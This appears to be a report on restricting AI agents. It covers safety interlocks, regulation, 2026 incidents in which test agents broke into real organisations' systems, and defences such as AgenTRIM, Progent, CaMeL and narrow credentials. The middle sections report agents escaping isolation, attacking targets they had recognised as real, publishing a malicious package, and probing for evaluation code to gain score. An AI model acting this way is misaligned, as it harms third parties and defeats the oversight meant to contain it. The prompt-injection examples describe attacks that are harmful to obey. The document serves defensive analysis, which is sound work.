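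According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, the agent in the published pilots writes a fixed script that then runs without it. This is a sensible way to address the problem of speed. A person can read the script and test it on an empty machine, and its instructions won't change later. But the script also won't detect anything the agent failed to anticipate, so the machine still needs its own protection.

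If a safety limit comes from a description that a user typed, a misplaced decimal point could make the limit wrong. Anthropic's announcement does not explain who checks the description, or what stops the device if the driver crashes. Claude also mistook errors caused by foam in the samples for software bugs, and Genentech's researchers had to point out the real cause.

Anthropic acknowledges that experts still have to supervise, and it is writing further safety tests with its partners. According to Strands Agents, the project behind an Amazon Web Services library that will support MHS, users must apply for access to the preview while Anthropic and Janelia validate the safety design. Supporters of limits recommend this kind of early, staged access. The next stage will be much harder to reverse, because Anthropic plans to make the standard open source and nobody can withdraw an open specification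 once it is published.

### Interlocks and emergency stops

Machine builders have long assumed that the controlling software will sometimes be wrong. An *interlock* is a device or circuit that blocks a dangerous physical action whatever the software commands, like the switch that stops a microwave oven when someone opens the door. An emergency stop halts a machine without relying on the main program. Engineers keep such safety functions separate from an industrial robot's main controller, so that one fault is unlikely to disable both.

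The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine of the 1980s, shows how hardware safeguards can keep software errors from injuring people. An earlier model had independent circuits that prevented unsafe doses, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported in their 1993 investigation that the earlier model had contained one of the same software errors without hurting anyone, because its circuits blocked the unsafe doses.

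Developers of robot models accept the same principle. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends checking physical limits, distance from people and authorisation while the robot runs, and keeping an emergency stop that works independently of these checks. Google's models can halt a robot when a person comes close, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature is not a guaranteed, safety-rated system.

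That distinction is largely about evidence. At a reliability level common for industrial robots, a safety function may have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. GPT-6 Astra with gates had a flawless result in simulation, but that result covers 276 runs of roughly four minutes each, or about 19 hours. These figures give an idea of how far a model that judges safety is from replacing a certified stop, though they don't measure quite the same thing.

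Hardware limits support the case for acting early because they can remain effective as models improve. A sandbox may weaken as models become better at finding software flaws, but a relay that cuts the power to a motor has no software to exploit. Many modern safety systems are programmable, however. In 2017 attackers used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. An operator who wants a safety system to withstand a capable agent has to prevent the agent from reaching it, including through the network and the engineers' laptops.

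Stopping is not always safe either. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a robot that releases its grip may drop a hot pan on someone. Engineers have to decide each machine's safe state in advance, which is easier for a lathe than for a robot that could be holding anything.

### Rules for machines and industrial plants

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes some of this practice law. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. An outside body must assess safety components that rely on self-evolving machine learning. It is unclear how far "self-evolving" covers a language model whose parameters stay fixed after training but whose behaviour can change greatly with its instructions.

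Under the regulation, someone who substantially modifies a machine, physically or digitally, can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. Connecting an agent to an existing robot arm might count as such a modification if it creates a hazard that the maker did not plan for and that requires new guards. A laboratory that makes the connection just by installing a driver may not realise that it could have taken on these duties.

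In December 2025, American, Australian, British and other cyber agencies published joint guidance for power stations, water works and factories, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical processes. The agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions in these systems. They want people to remain responsible and plants to keep a way of operating safely when the AI fails. They also suggest sending data out of the plant for the AI to analyse, so the AI doesn't need a permanent connection into the control network. The plant then gets much of the benefit of read access without granting write access.

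These rules work best when somebody can state what the machine is for. A manufacturer assesses the intended uses and the misuses it can reasonably foresee. A welding robot in a fenced cell has few of either, but a general-purpose agent can give the same arm a new task every hour. Limits on speed, force and movement space still work well with an agent, because they restrict the arm whatever the task.

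Force limits and obstacle avoidance protect much less against harm from what a robot arm is holding, or where it puts it, than against collisions. A robot can lower a phone into water without hitting an obstacle or exceeding a force limit. A factory can reduce this problem by controlling which objects enter the robot's work area and reassessing the risks when the agent receives a new kind of job. Few households could do the same, and a home robot will encounter the widest range of objects and people with no safety engineer present.

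## What did the 2026 test incidents at AI laboratories show?

AI developers test how well a model can break into computers by giving it invented targets in an isolated environment. To see the model's full ability, they often switch off safeguards that a finished product would have, so safety depends mostly on the isolation. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all found that agents in such tests had entered other organisations' real systems. OpenAI's agents also used government websites in ways nobody had intended, and AISI had an incident in a test where it had deliberately given agents internet access.

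| Case | Intended access | Actual access | Safeguards | What the agents reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Simulated network, no internet | Open internet, by mistake | Classifiers and monitoring off, safety training kept | Systems of three organisations, including a live database | Anthropic, in a July review |
| Google, May | Simulated network, no internet | Open internet, by mistake | Unclear | Systems of three companies | Unclear; the laboratories knew by late July |
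| OpenAI, July | Isolated environment, no internet | Internet, after agents overcame the isolation | Reduced | Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI, government websites | Apparently web search for public facts | Web access, used far more aggressively than intended | Unclear | Public data only, as far as anyone has found | OpenAI's review and outside researchers |
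| AISI | Open internet | Open internet | Some filters off | Real people and organisations, with no known harm | AISI |

### An open connection

Anthropic's incidents all came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, supplied the environment. Claude's instructions described it as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where Claude could look. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

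That is about one run in 23,500, but most of those runs presumably never brought Claude into contact with a real target, so the figure does not measure how likely a model with an open connection is to attack somebody. The rate was much higher in the AI Security Institute's tests, where agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they could do if misused. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told these agents what they must not do online. The two sets of tasks were different, but the comparison suggests how misleading a low overall rate can be when few of the runs gave the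 model an opportunity to attack a real target.

Google's incidents in May closely resembled Anthropic's: Irregular was again running the exercise, the model again had internet access by mistake, and the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Sabin reported in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (2026) that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Irregular says the same security problems led to similar incidents with other laboratories' models, so one supplier's mistake affected several developers.

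A simple check would probably have prevented all of these incidents. Before each run, a short program inside the test environment could try to contact an outside address, and if it succeeded, the run would not start. Anthropic lists validating every internet path among the measures that could have helped. But the check only works if everyone agrees that the connection should fail, because an engineer who expects internet access won't treat a working connection as a problem. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the laboratories were not fully aligned on procedures, and that these evaluations typically did have internet access.

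### What the models did when the targets looked real

The three Claude models behaved differently once there were signs that they had left the simulation. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, obtained credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. In two of them it decided that the company must be part of the exercise, and it did not stop in any of the four.

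Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack its fictional target by publishing a malicious package for the target's computers to install. It published the package on PyPI, the real public registry for Python software. Early in its reasoning, it had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

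The newest, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the system was not part of the exercise. Sabin reports that Gemini also stopped once it recognised that it had entered real companies' systems.

This might mean that newer models behave better. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with that, but warns that three isolated incidents can't establish it. AISI's results are less encouraging. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

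Even the research model broke into a company before it stopped. A closed connection would have protected that company whatever the model inferred about its surroundings.

### The Hugging Face breach

In OpenAI's most serious incident, by contrast, the agents started without an open internet connection and overcame their isolation. A quick test for internet access would probably have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

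The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit flaws in software to retrieve an answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. But agents rarely gave up, and the ones that were stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

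OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. By their count, which Willison relays, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. When one agent found a credential, the others could use it too, which is the kind of indirect access Parisel wanted reviewers to count. Some agents refused to take part. Another hesitated to attack an outside company but continued when a fellow agent posted a go-ahead.

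In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff then closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the affected system, but agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day OpenAI recorded the rebuild as complete. The leaders handling the outage did not know how much the earlier observations mattered. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response, which is the main point of *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

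### An ordinary search task

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used American government websites in unexpected ways. They accessed public information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, the company found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to SEC systems.

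*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, by the outside researchers Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), describes a more aggressive case in which agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education site on 17 June. The agents were apparently trying to answer a benchmark question about school counsellors and bullying, and made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to break into the site. Cable and colleagues found no sign that any agent obtained non-public data, and the department saw no effect on its services. The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is circumstantial but fairly strong, since more than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt when KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* appeared two days after the disclosure.

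This case did far less damage than the Hugging Face breach, but it may matter more for everyday access. Nobody seems to have asked these agents to hack anything. A request for information can carry an attack, and an agent can send 200,000 requests. Yet web search is one of the first permissions people give an agent, usually because they assume that looking something up can't do much harm. Read-only access therefore needs limits too, such as a cap on the number of requests to one site.

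### Months before anyone noticed

Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company found it in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic had been able to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Cable and colleagues reported the attempt on the Department of Education 100 days after it happened. SecurityWeek covers another case, in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems posted on an outside website for weeks. The site's moderator kept trying to delete the posts, but no monitoring caught the activity for three months.

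Hugging Face did much better, since it detected and contained the intrusion itself, as OpenAI acknowledged. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. As of late September, OpenAI was still reviewing past activity and had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). More cases will probably emerge, so the known incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

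### The effect of the missing safeguards

After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and standing instructions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its own incidents.

This is good news for people who use the finished products, and it shows how much a model's behaviour depends on the software around it. But OpenAI made the measurement itself, on a single benchmark, and heavy use of a product can outweigh a lower rate, as it did for the successor model in the earlier invented example.

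Monitoring might also have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved this system using what it learned from the incident, and it is easier to spot a known kind of misbehaviour in old records than to recognise a new kind as it happens.

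Developers will still sometimes need to test a model without safeguards to measure what the model itself can do. Limits on access matter most in those tests, which OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't covering in July.

### How far a foothold reaches

An agent can gain access that nobody has granted it. The clearest measurement of this so far is the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published in December 2026. The institute built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, to a reviewed security design with no deliberately planted way in. It then tested whether three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, could find a route through the network by themselves.

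GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, failed every time. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had the best result on an older AISI network, with 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts, according to AISI.

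*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 also stresses that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error had given the model a head start. The result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version of the model to break into a well-defended company. Even so, the UK's NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

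For a company that already uses agents, the difference between the models is probably more important than the record time. If the company had confined GPT-5.6 Sol to one part of a network like this, the confinement would have worked. Switching to GPT-6 Astra could have put the whole network within the agent's reach without any change in permissions. The public model's safeguards would make an attempt to break out much less likely, but the network itself would no longer stop it.

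### Operational failure or warning shot?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. The models had an instruction to attack and a false assurance that they could not reach anything real. This explanation fits the research model well but Opus 4.7 less well, because Opus 4.7 kept attacking after its own reasoning had identified the target as real. Anthropic concedes that the distinction isn't sharp and that Mythos 5's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour.

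OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no person directed. The company first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, but *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* traces it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

Some outside experts object to describing the agent as "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, argues that the agent did what it was asked and simply cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word if it means that the agent's behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had malicious goals of its own. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur,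 says the testing was normal but the models' ability had changed. He also thinks OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world completely.

Woodward and Hobbhahn spoke before OpenAI published its full account, and that account makes it harder to accept that the agents were simply obeying instructions. Most of them already had the correct answers but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found those answers. It didn't, so the continued attacks gained them nothing. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, though malice isn't needed to explain it.

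If the problem is mainly operational, developers can expect closing the open connections to end most of it. But if training has produced models that will do almost anything for a score, those models will look for another way out.

### Will stronger models defeat any limit?

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. A developer can strengthen its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable six months later, and if their motives are the same, they will try their hardest to find the remaining holes.

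The events of 2026 give this argument a lot of support. OpenAI's July repairs did not keep the agents offline for long, and a network that stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time did not stop GPT-6 Astra in any completed run. A limit that stops only some harmful actions can still prevent much of the loss, but Zero Energy suggests that a limit can go from stopping every attempt to stopping none within a few months. A company may therefore not see a gradual decline that would warn it in time.

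Confining a model during training can make the problem worse. In a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their environment for hidden files and evaluation code, and that the training reinforced this behavior. The WebGPT researchers had worried about the same mechanism in 2021. A developer that restricts a model but rewards it for results, without checking how it got them, may be teaching it to evade restrictions.

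Limits alone are therefore not enough for highly capable models. But Cotra's forecast assumes that the agents' motives stay the same, and Cotra wants researchers and governments to work on those motives and agree on rules that someone enforces. Progress on these would make limits more useful. If better training and instructions cut escape attempts by 99%, and a sandbox stops 90% of the rest, the number of successful escapes would be 0.1% of the original number of attempts. That calculation is optimistic because the models that ignore their instructions may also be the best at escaping.

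In most of the incidents, no model defeated a limit. Claude and Gemini used connections that people had left open, and closing them would have stopped a model of any strength that was not trying to break out. Some limits also leave a stronger model little to attack. An agent can't steal a credential that nobody has stored within its reach, and a test environment with no outside connection, as Saxe suggests, is much harder to leave than one with a guarded exit. Removing the connection makes some tests less realistic and much less convenient.

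A barrier that eventually fails can still give defenders time to respond. The fastest attack on Zero Energy took more than five hours with nobody watching. If an alarm had gone off in the first hour, a security team could have disconnected the agent before it finished, provided that somebody knew what the alarm meant and had the authority to act. OpenAI's experience in May suggests that this can't be taken for granted.

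The objection is not a reason to wait. If a limit will hold for only a year, a developer that leaves it off for that year loses all of its protection. A breach that did limited damage also showed OpenAI that its teams had failed to pass on warnings, and a stronger model could have done far more damage before OpenAI learned this. The objection does mean that developers cannot set a limit once and trust it from then on. A sandbox that held GPT-5.6 Sol needs a new test before GPT-6 Astra runs inside it, and the new model should not get the old one's access until that test has been passed.

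## Which technical limits work, and what do they cost?

Most limits on agents are versions of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Administrators usually apply it by giving each program an account with fixed permissions. This works for a payroll program, which does the same job every month, but it suits agents badly because one agent may summarise a report in the morning and repair a database in the afternoon, and permissions that cover both jobs are too broad for either.

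Ordinary software often has more permissions than it needs, too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts that used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub.

### Five limits on one expenses claim

Suppose an employee asks an agent to file the expenses for a trip to Lisbon. The receipts are in the employee's mailbox, the charges are on a company card, and the claim goes into the finance system. One receipt contains hidden text telling any AI agent to change the bank account for repayments. The company can limit the agent in five places.

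| Where the limit applies | Limit for the expenses agent | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can see | Search mail, read card charges, create and submit a claim | Changing the bank account, because the agent has no tool for it |
| Whether a call may go ahead now | Submit only after the employee has confirmed the total | Filing a half-finished or misread claim |
| Which arguments the call may contain | The employee's own name, the dates of the trip, at most €800 | A claim for somebody else, or for €8,000 |
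| How much data comes back | Receipts from those four days and one month's charges on one card | Exposing the rest of the mailbox |
| What a sub-agent inherits | A helper that reads receipts gets the files and no access to the finance system | Hidden text reaching a model that can file claims |

A list of permitted tools is the easiest limit to write, but it lets an agent that can submit expense claims submit any claim. Limits on the arguments passed to a tool, such as the amount claimed, are much tighter, but somebody has to know in advance what a reasonable claim looks like. An €800 limit, for example, would block an honest claim that includes a €900 hotel bill.

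### Filtering tools at each step

AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and bank accounts, includes a simple tool filter. Before the task starts, a model picks the tools it expects to need, and the harness removes the rest. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, describe a system that adjusts the list as the agent works:

1. Before anyone uses the agent, AgenTRIM searches its code for tools, runs the agent to trigger each one, and writes a new description based on what the tool did.
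2. A model labels tools that make lasting changes as high-risk and tools that only read as low-risk.
3. At each step, the agent proposes some tool calls. If all of them are low-risk, every low-risk tool stays available. If all are high-risk, the harness exposes only those tools. If the agent mixes the two, the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.
4. A separate judge model approves or rejects each high-risk call. It sees a summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning.

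Rewriting tool descriptions helps against the false labels that suppliers can attach. In tests, attacks using instructions hidden in tool descriptions stopped working once AgenTRIM had rewritten the descriptions. A tool that behaved well during testing and badly afterwards would presumably still get through.

Hidden text in a receipt could trick the expenses agent into proposing a change of bank account. If the company has left the tool for making that change in the inventory, the filter passes the call to the judge. Protection then depends on the judge detecting that the change is unrelated to the claim. The judge's summary draws partly on what the tools returned, so an attacker may be able to influence the judge as well.

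Betser and colleagues compared AgenTRIM with AgentDojo's own defences, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and the benchmark's most effective standard attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 60.4% | 24.3% |
| Tool filter, set once | 62.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% |
| Classifier that detects injections | 40.6% | 26.8% | 5.0% |
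| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 78.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% |
| AgenTRIM | 77.1% | 69.2% | 2.3% |

AgenTRIM prevented about nine in ten of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, and the agent also completed more tasks. The limit itself probably doesn't explain the extra tasks, because repeating the user's request raised completion slightly more than AgenTRIM did. The repetition may have helped because GPT-4o tended to lose track and call the same tool over and over, and AgenTRIM's progress summaries also remind it of the goal. With AgenTRIM, the average task took 8.8 seconds instead of 4.9 and cost about twice as much.

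Most of the remaining attacks came from one injection that told the agent to open a web address. It worked about half the time, because AgenTRIM labels opening a page as reading by default. An organisation can relabel such tools, but when the researchers labelled every tool high-risk, the agent completed far fewer tasks.

### Written rules and a solver

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that cover a tool's arguments as well as its name, so they can allow a €40 claim and block a €4,000 one, which a list of allowed tools can't do. A rule for the expenses agent might allow `create_claim` only for this employee and up to €800. The software blocks any call that no rule allows. Ordinary code makes the check, so persuasive text in a receipt can't change the result.

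Few people would write new rules for every request, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's task and propose changes as the agent learns more. Hidden text could trick that model into proposing a rule the attacker wants, so a program called a solver checks whether each proposed change would allow any call that the old rules did not. The change takes effect if it allows no new calls. Otherwise it needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen beforehand.

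Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. At first the agent is allowed only to find that email. The email asks for a summary of recent Slack messages, so the rules have to expand to let the agent read them. One of those messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox, which would also require an expansion. The solver identifies both changes as expansions but cannot determine which one the user would want.

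With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. To make the test hard, the researchers automatically approved every rule change that expanded the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer had relatively little to do.

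These figures don't show that Progent is better than AgenTRIM. Without any defence, attacks on GPT-4o in the same benchmark succeeded 24.3% of the time in one paper and 39.9% in the other, so the set-ups clearly differed. GPT-4o is also an old model that is easy to trick. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, succeeded only 6.8% of the time without any defence and 0.5% with Progent. As models become harder to trick, a limit like this prevents fewer attacks per thousand tasks, while the extra model calls for writing rules still take time and money.

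On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, an outside review, notes that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. The 2026 review also warns that malicious tool results could loosen the rules through the update mechanism. The solver shows when an update would loosen the rules, but a careless approver can still accept it.

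### The same permissions for interfaces and web pages

Progent does not work for agents that click on a screen, because a click at a certain position has no named recipient or amount for a rule to check. AC4A, Sharma and Grossman's permission system, addresses this by specifying what the agent may access instead of which tools it may use.

Each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar contains years, months and days, while a payment card has a security code, an expiry date and transactions. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, such as reading the January 2026 transactions on one card. When the agent calls an interface or uses part of a web page, AC4A works out which resources that requires and refuses unless the user has granted the agent access to all of them. The expenses agent could read one month's charges on the bank's website without access to the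 card's security code.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that uses Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. These case studies show that one set of permissions can cover both kinds of access, but they don't measure how many attacks the system stops or how many tasks it breaks.

The main burden falls on application developers, who have to map their interfaces and pages to resources. AC4A enforces whatever they specify, including their mistakes. Even a correct mapping can reveal more than the user expects. For example, an agent allowed to see only this week's calendar can infer next week's meeting if the entry is marked "weekly".

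### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, starts from the idea that a model shouldn't choose actions after reading a stranger's text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work. For the expenses claim, it would go roughly like this:

1. A privileged model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program to find the receipts, extract the amounts, compare them with the card charges and create the claim.
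2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs an amount from a receipt, the interpreter passes the receipt to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only the requested value.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks those records and allows or denies the call.

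The hidden text in the receipt reaches only the quarantined model, so it cannot add a step that changes the bank account. It can still make that model return €780 instead of €78. Because the system tracks where each value came from, a policy can block the submission of an amount found only in an outsider's document unless it matches a charge on the card.

The design suits requests whose steps are clear from the start, but it is poorly suited to "do whatever Alice's email asks", because the plan would have to come from the untrusted email. Progent can handle that request by expanding its rules, but somebody has to approve the expansion.

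Estimates of how many tasks agents can complete with CaMeL vary a lot. Its developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Betser and colleagues give a much lower completion rate, and report that agents using CaMeL or another defence take roughly three to nine times as long as an undefended agent. They couldn't run CaMeL with GPT-4o, so their figures for it are second-hand and mix models and set-ups. CaMeL seems likely to make agents several times slower, but the drop in completed tasks could be fairly small or very large, depending on the work.

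CaMeL checks its policies only when a tool call is about to happen. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that an agent may therefore work for an hour before a check shows that the last step needs an approval the plan never requested. CaMeL also has no natural way to express rules about the whole job, such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a map of all its possible paths and checks the rules before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of the failure and can try again. Because the map simplifies loops, CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

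### Sandboxes and approved addresses

A sandbox works at a lower level than these systems. It often includes an allowlist of approved addresses, and the harness or a network filter checks each outgoing connection against it. If the expenses agent writes a script to convert receipts, the sandbox can stop the script from opening other files or contacting an unapproved server, whatever the script contains. The check takes very little time compared with the model's work, but the agent can't do tasks that need an address nobody thought to approve, such as a currency converter's.

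An allowlist restricts where data can go, but not what data is sent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The earlier leak from Claude Cowork similarly went through an approved address. Tracking where each value came from covers part of this gap, so the two methods work well together.

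A sandbox's effectiveness also depends on the model inside it, as OpenAI's agents and the AI Security Institute's test network showed in 2026. A permission rule on the finance system's own server is harder to get around than a barrier on the machine where the agent runs code, though a capable agent may attack that server too.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a guideline for agent designers. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive data or systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a job needs all three, a person should supervise the agent. This resembles the lethal trifecta, but the third property includes changing things as well as sending data out.

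The expenses agent has all three, because strangers wrote the receipts, the card statement is private, and filing a claim changes the finance system. The company could have the employee confirm each claim, or split the job between two sessions. One would read the receipts and output only dates, amounts and business names, and the other would compare these with the card charges and file the claim.

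Splitting helps only if what passes between the sessions is safe. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point out that starting a new session isn't enough if it picks up the same three properties. A date and a number leave little room for an instruction, but a free-text "description" field could carry the attack into the next session.

Designers can apply the rule on paper with almost no effort and catch dangerous designs before anyone builds them. But like avoiding the trifecta, it isn't a complete defence, and any two of the three aren't necessarily safe together.

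### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

A convenient credential can give an agent far more access than its task needs. According to Parkinson and colleagues, an agent with an older type of GitHub token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two tools, both read-only. A narrower token would have blocked a reported attack in which text in a public repository steered an agent into publishing private code. But if the user then asked the agent to fix a failing build, it would need a broader token, because that task requires write access.

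OpenAI recommends solving this with a chain of credentials. Starting a task creates a token tied to the user, the running agent and the purpose. The harness exchanges it for short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource and action, and keeps them out of the text the model sees. For the expenses claim, the agent would get one credential to read one month's charges and another to create one claim.

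Limiting what a credential can do matters more than limiting how long it lasts, because expiry protects mainly against forgotten credentials. The token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file might have been useless if it had expired after its original job. But the deletion took nine seconds, so a valid one-hour token with the same permissions would have allowed just as much damage.

Microsoft also advises giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose, instead of letting it share a password or reuse an existing service account. A company can then see which agent made a call and on whose behalf, and switch off that agent without locking out a person. The identity doesn't stop a bad call by itself.

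*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists the drawbacks of narrow tokens. A company needs software to issue and track them, and they can complicate work that crosses several systems. AgentDojo doesn't measure these drawbacks because it doesn't involve credentials.

Narrow credentials mostly reduce how much a successful attack destroys, so their benefit is also hard to see in an attack success rate. In a pilot with 80 simulated scenarios, *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* found two agents that each fell for 20% of attacks but differed 89-fold on a score for the damage done. The paper's defence, BlastGuard, combines narrow tokens with trial runs and a log for undoing changes. It reduced unauthorised damage and kept 87.5% of the ordinary tasks working. The pilot is small, but evaluations should count damage as well as successful attacks.

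### Elastic least privilege

Agents with narrow credentials constantly request more access, and people tend to grant too much to stop the interruptions. In October 2026, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa proposed instead giving an agent a small baseline of permissions and letting it gain more for a limited time, up to a boundary its owner has set. Each temporary grant uses up part of a budget that refills gradually. A ceiling forbids some combinations regardless of the remaining budget, including all three properties in the Rule of Two together.

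The price per minute is:

**cost = closeness to the ceiling × sum of (power of each extra permission × repeat factor)**

In the researchers' example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The closeness multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The repeat factor starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests.

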